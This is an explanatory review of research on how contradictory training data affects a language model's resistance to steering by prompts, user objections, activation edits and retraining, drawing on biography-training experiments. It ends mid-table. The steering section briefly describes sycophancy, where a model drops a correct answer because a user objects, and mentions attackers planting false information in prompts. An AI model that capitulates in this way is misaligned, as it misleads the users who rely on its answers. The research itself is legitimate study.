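# Does training on contradictory sources make language models harder or easier to steer?

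## What contradictory training and steering mean

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from very large collections of documents that disagree with one another. The documents give different dates for the same event, repeat outdated figures, and argue opposite sides of moral and political questions. Later in training, people grade the models' answers, and the graders disagree too.

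Researchers want to know how contradictions in the training sources affect a model when someone tries to change its answers after training. One guess is that contradictions leave the answers unstable, so that any document or insistent user can overturn them. Another is that exposure to rival accounts makes a model better at telling strong evidence from weak. The experiments are hard to compare, partly because "contradictory" and "steer" each have several meanings.

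### How a model is trained

Training starts with pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. An optimization procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. For example, Olmo 3's developers published their data and copies of the model saved at every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of "midtraining" on material chosen for code, mathematics and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the model to long documents.

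A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers use the same next-token procedure to make good answers to a set of prompts more probable. Preference optimization usually follows. Annotators pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to predict the annotators' choices, then trains the language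 model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Where knowledge can conflict

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights and can recall without help. In-context knowledge is what the prompt supplies. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts clashes into three types: intra-memory, context-memory and inter-context conflict. An ordinary question illustrates all three.

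Suppose a user asks a language model when the town swimming pool closes on Sundays. Some web pages in the model's pretraining data gave five o'clock and others gave six, so its weights encode both answers to some degree. This is intra-memory conflict. If the user pastes in a notice giving seven o'clock, the notice contradicts the weights, which is context-memory conflict. If the user pastes in two notices, one giving seven and one giving eight, they contradict each other, which is inter-context conflict. This would happen even if the training text never mentioned the pool.

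Contradictory training produces intra-memory conflict directly. It is unclear whether it also changes how a model responds when a prompt introduces a context-memory or inter-context conflict. Researchers have studied context-memory conflict far more than intra-memory conflict, for which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines intra-memory conflict by its cause, contradictory versions of a fact in the training data. Xu and colleagues define it by its symptom, different answers when the same question is reworded. They list two other possible causes of this symptom: the randomness with which models usually pick each token, and "knowledge editing", in which engineers change single facts in the weights but leave related ones untouched. So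 a model that gives inconsistent answers hasn't necessarily learned from contradictory sources.

### Kinds of contradiction

The familiar case is a contradiction between documents, as when the town's website gives five o'clock and a tourist guide gives six. The two pages usually appear at different points in training, so their information is combined only in the model's weights. If the contradiction is within one document, with five o'clock at the top and six at the bottom, the top is already in the model's context when it predicts the bottom, and copying the earlier time produces a wrong prediction. Training on such pages can therefore affect how much the model relies on its context, as well as what it stores.

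Experimenters often control these things by training small models on biographies. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) builds its paragraphs from profiles with a birth date, birth city, university and major. The training, context and test sentences are all worded differently so that a model can't pass the test by reciting a memorized sentence.

Wrong answers also differ in how consistent they are with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct derivation and once with an error. In one version the errors were random, and in another they were coherent, meaning that one false rule generated every error for a given type of problem. In the pool example, random errors would be mistyped hours, while coherent errors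 would come from a directory that lists every venue in town an hour late. A model can learn the directory's mistake as a rule and then predict the wrong hours about as well as the correct ones.

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in Krestnikov's data would give the correct answer half the probability in either version. It could still look truthful on the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. If there are ten equally common wrong answers, each gets a twentieth of the probability, far less than the correct answer's half. Krestnikov instead compares the correct answer with all the possible wrong ones combined, and on that measure the model would score exactly 0.5.

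Some contradictions involve no error. If the pool closed at six until last spring and has closed at five since, both pages were right when they were written. Or the pages may disagree about whether the pool should open on Sundays, which is a matter of opinion. Augenstein separates static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. *ConflictBank* (Su et al., 2024) adds conflicts that are only apparent because the same name refers to different things, such as two towns called Newport, each with a pool.

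Sorting thousands of facts this way is hard because it is difficult to tell how much the sources in a pretraining corpus disagree about each one. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanovic, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, counting edits as a sign that a fact changes and reversions, where one editor undoes another's work, as a sign of dispute. These proxies are rough, and the choice of definition can determine the result. DYNAMICQA found that changing facts were harder to update through the prompt than static ones, while another benchmark, MULAN, found them easier. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) reproduced both findings under their original conditions, but neither generalized beyond them.

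Preference data can contradict itself too, when annotators mark opposite answers as better. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, create this artificially by reversing the label on a random 25% or 45% of training questions. Disagreement of this sort need not act like disagreement in text. Next-token training pulls a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its data, so a 55-to-45 split among documents should leave something like a 55-to-45 split in the model. Preference optimization can go well past that. In the standard form of RLHF that Dierking and colleagues set out, the ideal trained model's odds between answers *a* and *b* are

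new odds = old odds × exp(β × (reward of *a* − reward of *b*)),

where β grows as developers loosen the penalty for drifting away from the original model. A reward model fitted to a 55-to-45 split would put the reward gap at about 0.2. With β at 10, chosen here for illustration, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, and a model that began undecided ends at 88 to 12.

### Kinds of steering

The simplest way to steer a model is to put evidence in its prompt. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tests this on 31 models by stating in the prompt that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland.

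An instruction works differently because it specifies which answer or viewpoint the user wants. Dierking and colleagues instruct a model to answer from one side of a cultural value, such as individualism, and separately from the opposite side. They count a question as steerable only if the model follows the instruction both times. A model can pass this test and still have a strong default. For example, it might argue for Sunday opening when asked to, but recommend closing whenever it has no such instruction.

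After the model has answered, a user may object by expressing doubt, naming another answer or giving reasons. Capitulation means dropping an answer because the user objects, whereas deference means moving towards a claim that was already in the prompt when the model answered. Either is sycophancy when the model sacrifices accuracy to agree with the user. A bare "Are you sure?" provides almost no evidence about a pool's opening hours, so dropping a correct answer in response is hard to defend, but a good argument may well justify changing the answer.

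Further training changes the weights, so its effects outlast the conversation. Editing activations leaves the weights unchanged and alters the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a prompt, for instance by replacing them with those from a run on a different prompt. A model could be easy to retrain but hard to persuade in conversation, so success with one method is weak evidence about another.

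Whether easy steering is desirable depends on the suggestion. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained while Argentina were football's world champions. If a user adds that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, the model ought to follow the prompt. But following the prompt is a weakness when an attacker has planted false information in it. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) therefore aims to increase reliance on memory where the context may mislead, and on context where the memory may be wrong or out of date. Counting changed answers can't distinguish good steering from bad unless the experimenter tests both true and false suggestions.

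### Firmness, push and flips

Even with false suggestions only, the count runs two things together. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a study of 13 saved models from base to release, pull them apart. Suppose a model's own answer is *a* and someone suggests *x*. Write *p*₀ for the model's probabilities without the suggestion and *p*ₛ for its probabilities with it. Then

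- firmness = log *p*₀(*a*) − log *p*₀(*x*)
- remaining lead = log *p*ₛ(*a*) − log *p*ₛ(*x*)
- push = firmness − remaining lead

All three are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. A value of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and a value of 2.2 means the model's own answer is nine times as probable as the suggested one.

A flip occurs when *x* becomes the model's top answer. This requires *x* to be at least as probable as *a*, so *a*'s remaining lead over *x* must be zero or less, which means the push was at least as large as the firmness. When there are more than two options, a push that large may not cause a flip, because a third answer may be more probable than *x*.

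Now take two invented models and give each of them four two-option questions, which they answer correctly, and then a false suggestion on each.

| Question | Model A: firmness | Model A: lead after a push of 2 | Model B: firmness | Model B: lead after a push of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 (flips) | 3 | −3 (flips) |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 (flips) | 5 | −1 (flips) |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 1 |
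| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 3 |

Both models flip on half the questions, but for different reasons. Model A flips because it was less confident at the start, with probabilities between 62% and 97%. Model B started at 95% or above on every question, but the suggestion moved it three times as far. If the suggestion had moved both models by 2, Model B would not have flipped on any question, and if it had moved both by 6, Model A would have flipped on all of them.

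De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) use much the same split in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, but they caution that a large push may partly reflect the scale of a model's log-odds, since a more confident model tends to shift further in log-odds under the same pressure. They correct for this by dividing each push by the standard deviation of the model's own leads. Applying this correction to the table reduces the difference between the two models from threefold to 1.5-fold, and Model B is still easier to move.

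Contradictory training could make a model easier to steer by lowering its firmness (how strongly it favours an answer), by increasing the push, or both. Lower firmness might be an improvement, because a firm model can be badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. For example, a model might give 99% probability to answers it gets right 70% of the time. Firmness also makes wrong answers harder to correct, just as it protects right ones from bad suggestions.

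### Three possible outcomes

Contradictory training might produce calibrated judgment, incoherence, or deference to whoever speaks last. To show that the contradictions caused any of these, an experimenter needs a comparison model trained the same way but without the contradictions.

A model with calibrated judgment, answering without any suggestion, would be less firm where its sources disagreed, and about 70% of the answers it gave with 70% confidence would be right. It would also respond sensibly to suggestions. Yao and colleagues describe a model that keeps a firmly held answer despite an objection that gives no reason, gives a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and yields less the more firmly it held its answer.

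An incoherent model's answers would vary with things irrelevant to the question. The standard check, which *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes, is to paraphrase a question and compare the answers. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 was inconsistent on 13% of commonsense questions. Comparing single answers can mislead, though, because a well-calibrated model that puts 60% on five o'clock and 40% on six will sometimes give each if it picks its words at random in those proportions. Comparing the probabilities avoids this problem, since a calibrated model's stay near 60 to 40 under every wording, while an incoherent model's might be 95 to 5 under one wording and 5 to 95 under the next.

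One can test whether a model defers to the last speaker by putting two opposing claims in the prompt, then reversing their order. If the answer changes with the order, regardless of the claims' quality, the model is responding to their position. Ordinary models show some sign of this. *MillStone* (Su et al., 2025) found that larger models favour later pieces of evidence. The claims in such a test should be undated, because a pool's newer notice replaces its older one, and a model is right to follow the newer notice.

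## What theory predicts

### Why a model reproduces the split

Suppose 60% of the training texts that give the pool's Sunday closing time put it at five o'clock (answer A) and 40% put it at six (answer B), with nothing in the wording to show which is coming. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to whatever came next. If the model gives A a probability of *q* and B the rest, its average loss on these texts is

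loss = −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve, −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.6, where the loss is 0.67. A model that put 99% on A would have an average loss of 1.85, because its loss on each text that gave six o'clock would be 4.6. The ideal next-token predictor therefore reproduces the proportions of the rival claims, which is called frequency matching.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the argument. If a base model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would lower the loss, so a well-trained base model should be roughly calibrated to its training texts. Kalai and colleagues expect base models to copy the errors in those texts. If 60% of the texts say the pool closes at five, the model puts about 60% on five even if the pool really closes at six.

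Frequency matching predicts what the next text will contain, which is a different problem from working out the true closing time. Given 100 independent texts, each right 60% of the time, a 60-to-40 split favours A as the true time by 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to one.

Real models come close to matching the frequencies in their training data, but they also give some probability to other answers. After fine-tuning on contradictory biographies, the four models in *Where Knowledge Collides* gave the two rival answers almost equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 for GPT-2 XL. Together, the two answers received only 69% to 85% of the probability. The contradiction wasn't the only reason the rest went to other answers, since comparison models trained without it gave the correct answer a probability of just 60% to 66%.

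*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) would predict some leakage. It shows that a simplified network needs about *k* times as much capacity to store *k* equally likely continuations as to store one. In its experiments, small transformers trained on word sequences also made less accurate predictions in ambiguous contexts, and put probability on words that never followed those contexts. A two-way dispute is a mild case of such ambiguity. Training might also favour whichever answers compress into a simple rule. Krestnikov set out to test this idea, with frequency matching as the baseline.

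### Cues, sources and personas

Usually something in a text does help to predict which claim it will make. Say 60% of the texts come from local websites, which give A 90% of the time, and 40% from tourist guides, which give A 15% of the time. The overall split is still 60 to 40, but a model can lower its loss by working out which kind of source it is reading:

P(A | prompt) = P(local | prompt) × 0.9 + P(guide | prompt) × 0.15.

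A prompt that makes no claim about the pool can still shift the answer substantially through its style. If that style is nine times as common in guides as on local websites, the probability of a local source falls from 60% to 14%, and the probability of A falls from 60% to 26%.

This calculation averages over the sources. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model instead selects the single most likely explanation of its prompt. Such a model would give A the guides' 15%, and a small change in style could abruptly switch the answer.

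The same idea underlies a leading account of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that because documents are coherent over long stretches, a model must infer a hidden "concept" behind each one to predict it well. Given several examples in a prompt, the model infers the concept they share. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) treat pretraining data as a mixture of hidden tasks and prove that, under certain assumptions, examples in the prompt shift the model's predictions towards the right task. One assumption is that every task makes up some minimum share of the pretraining data. On their account, the prompt mostly identifies a task the model has already learned.

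This suggests that instructions can steer a model toward more positions if its training corpus contains many viewpoints. A model trained only on arguments for Sunday opening might argue against it poorly, no matter how clear the instruction is.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to truth. They hypothesize that reliable sources resemble one another, in style or in the facts they agree on, so a model can represent them as one "truthful persona" and infer from a prompt whether that persona is speaking. Fine-tuning the Alpaca model on true answers to some questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it to 10%, and the same amount of ordinary question-answering data did not improve it.

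They then built a toy dataset of contradictory arithmetic equations. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and each equation was labeled with the "agent" that produced it. In one version, some agents were reliable on every operator. When a new agent had been truthful on some operators, a model trained on this data also gave true answers for that agent on an operator it had never seen the agent use. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, and the model gave false answers even for the new agent with the most truthful record. So the model could use truthfulness as a general cue only when some agents were reliable on every operator.

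The first model also appeared to compute both answers before picking one. Simple classifiers applied to its internal activations recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, compared with under 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. If large models work like this, a model trained on contradictory sources still computes the answer it doesn't give, and steering only has to change which answer it picks. A cue that the speaker is reliable could then change many answers at once, even if the cue only imitates reliable sources. But the experiment labelled every agent explicitly, whereas a real model must infer the source from its prose. Joshi and colleagues also don't know which features define the persona in real text.

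### One claim against a stored answer

Now suppose a user states that the pool closes at six. The model has stored odds of 60:40 for A, and claims like this one are right with probability *r*. With only two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives

new odds for B = old odds for B × *r*/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 90%, the odds for B rise from 40:60 to 6:1, a probability of about 86%. Changing the stored odds or the reliability of the claim gives the other cases.

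| Stored odds for A | Probability of B if such claims are right 90% of the time | Probability of B if they are right 55% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99:1 | 8% | 1% |
| 60:40 | 86% | 45% |

In log-odds, the firmness of the stored answer is 4.6 in the first row and 0.4 in the second. A claim with reliability *r* pushes against it by log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), which is 2.2 in the first column and 0.2 in the second. The claim flips the answer when its reliability exceeds the probability the model had stored for A.

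Contradictory training could change both quantities. It weakens the stored answer, which moves the model down the table. It may also teach the model that claims are often wrong, which moves it to the right and reduces the effect of every claim made against the answer. A model with both changes moves from the top left to the bottom right. B is then more probable than before, at 45% instead of 8%, but the claim itself adds only five percentage points and the answer doesn't change.

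The two effects can cancel exactly. If the stored probability of A equals the reliability of a claim for B, the model ends at 50:50, whether both are 99% or both are 60%. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether contradiction makes a model easier or harder to steer, because that depends on whether the stored probability or the claim's reliability falls further.

The effect probably depends on whether the contradictions are between documents or within them. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) analyses a simplified model that has two predictors, one using the weights and one copying from the context, and follows whichever should do better on each input. On that account, disagreement between documents should increase reliance on the prompt, because the weights become less reliable while the start of each document still predicts its end. Reliance on the prompt should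 fall if documents contradict themselves, because copying becomes unreliable.

There is some evidence that log-odds add up in real models much as Bayes' rule requires. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often it then answered in character. They fitted

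log-odds of the persona's answer = *b* + *am* + γ*N*^(1 − α),

where *b* is the model's starting log-odds, *m* the strength of an edit to its activations and *N* the number of examples. Predictions for held-out edit strengths correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Editing activations acted like a change to the starting odds, while examples acted like evidence with diminishing returns.

Because of diminishing returns, the number of examples needed to reverse an answer grows faster than the answer's firmness. A 99:1 answer is about 11 times as firm as a 60:40 one, but if α were 0.5, an illustrative value, reversing the 99:1 answer would take about 128 times as many examples as reversing the 60:40 one. Bigelow and colleagues modelled only two-way choices between a persona and its absence, so their results don't show how a model weighs several rival facts.

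### Where the assumptions fail

The worked example allowed two closing times. With more options, the effect of a claim also depends on how errors are spread among the wrong answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, show that if a source scatters its errors evenly over *K* − 1 wrong answers, the Bayesian push is log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) + log(*K* − 1). With ten possible closing times, a claim that is right only 55% of the time raises B from 40% to 88%, because a mistaken source would rarely say six. If mistaken sources all say six, the log(*K* − 1) term disappears and B rises only to about 45%. Training on coherent errors should therefore weaken later claims that repeat the same error, while training on random errors should leave most claims persuasive.

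The example also included only one claim. Two independent claims for B, each 90% reliable, raise its probability from 40% to 98%. If the second source copied the first, the second claim adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at the 86% reached after the first. A model that treats copies as independent is therefore easier to steer than it should be, regardless of how training changed its stored odds.

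Bayes' rule also gives the stored answer full weight, but real models don't. Across nine models answering arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that a suggested answer cut the weight on the model's original log-odds to between 0.20 and 0.65, compared with 1 under Bayes' rule. At a weight of 0.4, odds of 99:1 count as only about 6:1, so a 90% reliable claim raises the probability of B to 59% instead of 8%. If the odds start at 60:40, the same claim raises it to 88% instead of 86%. The difference between a settled and a disputed answer therefore shrinks from 78 percentage points to 29. If other kinds of question behave like arithmetic, making the stored answer less certain matters less than the simple theory implies.

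Another omission is the amount of evidence behind the odds. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with coins. One head in two tosses and 20 in 40 both imply a 50% chance of heads, but one more head should raise the first estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%. When they gave nine models such evidence, the models gave a list of 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary of the same 64 the weight of 9 to 151. The models seemed to hold a prediction without a stable record of the evidence for it. The evidence was in the prompt, so it remains open whether a model's weights distinguish a split of six training texts to four from one of 6,000 to 4,000.

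Finally, the derivation of frequency matching covers only cross-entropy training, meaning pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds no theoretical reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, though its theory doesn't rule it out. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Later training may therefore remove an assistant's 60:40 split before any user challenges it. Rewards for agreeing with users could separately change the push.

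### What order should do

An ideal Bayesian reasoner adds the evidence from independent claims to its log-odds, so the order of the claims doesn't matter. Suppose a model starts at 60:40 for answer A over answer B, then reads one claim for each, both undated and 90% reliable. The claims cancel, so the model should end at 60:40 whichever it read last.

Underweighting breaks this symmetry because, in Kawada and Kellis's formula, each new message reduces the weight of the model's earlier beliefs, including the effect of the previous message. With a weight of 0.4, the probability of A ends at 80% if the claim for A comes last and at 22% if it comes first. A model could therefore favor the latest message even if its training texts never disagreed. When Kawada and Kellis presented two messages in both orders, the later one counted for more, though by less than the formula predicts.

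*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a related requirement. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian reasoner's predictions shouldn't drift, on average, as it extends the sequence with its own guesses. The models met this requirement over short sequences but not longer ones.

A model that gives accurate probabilities can still be affected by the order of the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at four different positions among neutral padding. The model with the most accurate probabilities overall was also the one whose answers depended most on the position. Training can remove this dependence, at least on a narrow task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian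 assistant's recommendations, and reshuffling the evidence did not affect them.

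## Models trained from scratch on contradictory text

In theory, the effect of contradictory text on steering depends on whether the text lowers the probability of the stored answer more than it lowers the reliability of claims in the prompt. Studies of web text can't settle this, because nobody can vary its contradictions while holding everything else fixed. In two experiments, researchers instead generated the text themselves and trained small models on it from random starting weights, so they knew about every contradiction the models had seen.

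### Biographies with planted errors

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Minsung Kim and colleagues created 100,000 fictional people. They trained an 8-layer transformer on biographies of half of them and kept the other half for testing. Each training run took four to six hours on a single processor, so they could train a new model for each version of the corpus.

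In the Single version, a document has one paragraph per person. In the Repeated version, a document has two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. If a Repeated document covered only one person, a model could copy the earlier birth city without checking whose it was.

To add contradictions to Repeated, the researchers replaced values in the earlier paragraph with random ones, with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%, and left the later paragraph correct. A document might give someone's birthplace as Lagos near the top and Oslo further down. These random errors within one document are more like typos than disagreements between two sources.

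Everyone appears equally often in all of these versions. Kim and colleagues also made versions with Zipfian frequencies, in which the person at rank *r* is mentioned with a frequency proportional to 1/*r*. By that formula, the 2,500 most common people get about 74% of the mentions and the 2,500 rarest get about 0.5%.

Every 100 training steps they ran three tests, each on 200 people:

- **Recall:** ask about a person from the training text, with no other information in the prompt.
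- **Context use:** supply paragraphs about three people the model has never seen, then ask about one of them.
- **Conflict:** supply a paragraph about a person from the training text with the values changed, then record whether the answer matches the training text, the paragraph or neither.

The paragraph in the conflict test is always false, so a model is always right to keep its stored answer. The test therefore can't show whether a model would accept a true correction to something it had learned.

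### What 1% inconsistency changes

Models trained on Single learned to recall facts but never learned to use a paragraph in the prompt. Models trained on Repeated learned to use the paragraph first and to recall facts later. Kim and colleagues suggest that they learned in this order because one copying procedure works for everyone, while recall requires a separate fact for each person.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *How do language models learn facts?*, that models of this kind learn to recall facts late in training. Their models first learned which values were common overall, then stopped improving for a long stretch, and only then learned facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and during it the models developed the attention patterns that connect a question to the name of the person it is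 about.

When the two paragraphs always agreed, training never penalised copying, and the finished model followed the prompt in the conflict test. It did so even though it gave the correct value an average probability of 0.998 when it had no paragraph to read.

With 1% inconsistency, the model still followed the paragraph early in training, but it shifted to its stored answer as its recall improved. The shift came earlier at higher rates of inconsistency. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how accurate copying can be. If the earlier paragraph is right about 99% of the time, copying from it can't be more accurate than that, so once recall is more accurate, the model predicts the next word better from its weights. The same rule holds in the Bayesian example, where a claim overrides the stored answer only if the claim's reliability exceeds the stored answer's probability.

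The inconsistency barely changed the model's confidence in its stored answers. Their average probability was 0.997, compared with 0.998 in the clean model, so their log-odds against all other answers combined fell from roughly 6.2 to 5.8. Each wrong value was random, so training could not strongly reinforce any one of them. However, the false paragraph had less influence on the model's answers. It overturned a nearly certain answer in the clean model, but no longer did so after training with 1% inconsistency.

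### The cost, and how rare facts reduce it

The models trained on inconsistent text also got worse at using paragraphs about people they had never seen in training, and so had no stored facts about. At the end of training, their accuracy on the context-use test was as follows.

| Inconsistency | Everyone equally frequent | Skewed frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
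| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Early in training, the model attended mostly to the relevant value in the paragraph. Later it attended more to the person's name in the question, as it would when recalling a fact, even when it had learned no facts about that person. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that once the model can make nearly every prediction by recall, the copying mechanism receives little training signal and decays. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step, would speed this up. The shift in attention is only indirect evidence for this explanation.

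When people appear in the training text with skewed frequencies, the model keeps encountering some it hasn't memorised, so copying from the context stays useful. This preserved much of the model's ability to use context, though the recovery was only partial at 5% and 10% inconsistency.

The skew also made the model's behaviour depend on its stored knowledge. With 1% inconsistency, the model eventually kept its stored answers about the most frequent 5% of people. For the rarest 5%, it followed the paragraph throughout training, even for some people whose details it could recall correctly without a paragraph. When Kim and colleagues grouped facts by the probability of the stored answer, the model followed the false paragraph less in the higher-probability groups.

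Skewed frequencies alone did not produce this pattern. Without inconsistency, the model followed the paragraph at every level of confidence. For frequent people, it gave the paragraph's answer 69.5% of the time and its own 19.5% of the time. With 1% inconsistency, it gave the paragraph's answer 1.75% of the time and its own 97% of the time.

Of the three possible outcomes, this is closest to calibrated judgment, because the model yielded less where it had better grounds for its answer. But Kim and colleagues did not vary the quality of the evidence, so they can't say whether the model would trust a good source more than a bad one. The result also needed fairly particular conditions. When everyone appeared equally often and there were 100,000 people instead of 50,000, the model never learned to recall them. A much steeper skew in frequency also prevented recall, and with a much flatter one,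 the model's use of context faded.

### Editing and retraining the finished models

Kim and colleagues also tried to steer two of the models by editing their activations. They identified which attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) contributed most to using context. They then multiplied those heads' output by different amounts and repeated the conflict test for people who appeared often in the training text.

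| Output of the context heads | Clean training: follows the paragraph | 1% inconsistency: follows the paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | 7% | 0% |
| Halved | 40% | 0.5% |
| Unchanged | 69.5% | 1.75% |
| Doubled | 81.75% | 17.5% |

They conclude that the model trained on inconsistent text resists this kind of steering. Its final answers fit that conclusion, but it also started much further from the paragraph's answer. Comparing the two answer rates in log-odds, doubling the heads moved the model trained on inconsistent text by about 2.6 and the clean one by about 0.9. These figures are only a rough guide because they are based on how often each answer appeared, not on the model's probabilities, but they suggest that the edit itself worked at least as well after contradictory training.

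Kim and colleagues changed how finished models responded to prompts with another 500 steps of training on biographies of 1,000 people, compared with up to 16,000 steps in the original training. A model first trained on text with 1% inconsistency became more likely to follow the prompt after further training on consistent text. Further training on inconsistent text had the opposite effect on a model first trained on consistent text, which began to keep its confident answers when the prompt contradicted them. More inconsistency made this effect stronger.

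They propose this as a control for developers, who could put more inconsistency in the later training data of an assistant that searches the open web, and less in that of one that reads a curated legal or medical database. Adding inconsistency calls for some caution, since the table of context-use accuracy shows that inconsistency during pretraining also made models worse at reading about unfamiliar people. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the short retraining had the same effect.

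### Do larger models follow the same course?

Pretraining a large model many times would be very expensive, so Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing models. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining, and OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. They asked the models about capital cities, and invented 100 countries for the context-use test.

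Like the small models, the Pythia and OLMo models learned to use context first and to recall facts later. When the prompt contradicted a stored answer, they likewise shifted during training from the prompt's answer towards the stored one. At the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer 87% of the time and the prompt's answer 5% of the time, while OLMo-7B gave the stored answer 55% of the time and the prompt's answer 39% of the time. The larger Pythia models ended up relying more on their weights than the smaller ones. Pythia also kept its ability to use context about invented countries, as one would expect after training on a corpus full of rare facts.

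This evidence is correlational, because nobody varied the amount of inconsistency in Pythia's training text. A model might come to rely on its weights simply because its recall improves. The small model trained on clean biographies is a counterexample, since it recalled facts almost perfectly and still followed the prompt, but web text differs from those biographies in many other ways.

Fouilhé and colleagues also found an effect of size. Across the 31 models they tested, larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53. This is partly because small models often haven't memorised an answer. The smaller ones couldn't name the author of any book in the set, even without a conflict.

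*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) comes closer to measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model, because it reports how much the prompt raises the logit of a wrong answer (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). In the Cerebras-GPT family, false statements swayed the larger models less, but irrelevant text swayed them more. From the smallest model to the largest, the increase in the logit fell from 9.69 to 2.30 with a false statement and rose from 3.02 to 4.61 with irrelevant text.

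The evidence for an effect of frequency is weaker. Fouilhé and colleagues found at least a moderate correlation between how often a country is mentioned and reliance on memory in 17 of their 31 models. The correlation disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models may have been trained on so much text that they store information about even rarely mentioned countries well, or the study's general word counts may not match the models' real training data.

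They also found that the wording of the question can matter more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Testing with a single format, as Kim and colleagues did, therefore gives only a rough idea of how much a model relies on its prompt.

### What instruction tuning does to the balance

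Kim and colleagues next compared the two base models with versions fine-tuned on Tulu, a collection of instructions and model answers. Fine-tuning reversed the preference for stored answers, which fell from 87% to 18% of responses for Pythia-6.9B and from 55% to 21% for OLMo-7B. The researchers attribute this to instruction data that encourages a model to stick to the material it is given.

Other models have shown the opposite result. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They put a false statement in the prompt, either as one short sentence or as a longer passage with supporting detail. For example, the sentence might say only that Lionel Messi plays basketball, while the passage might add that he was drafted into the NBA.

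| Model | False prompt | Follows it before tuning | Follows it after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
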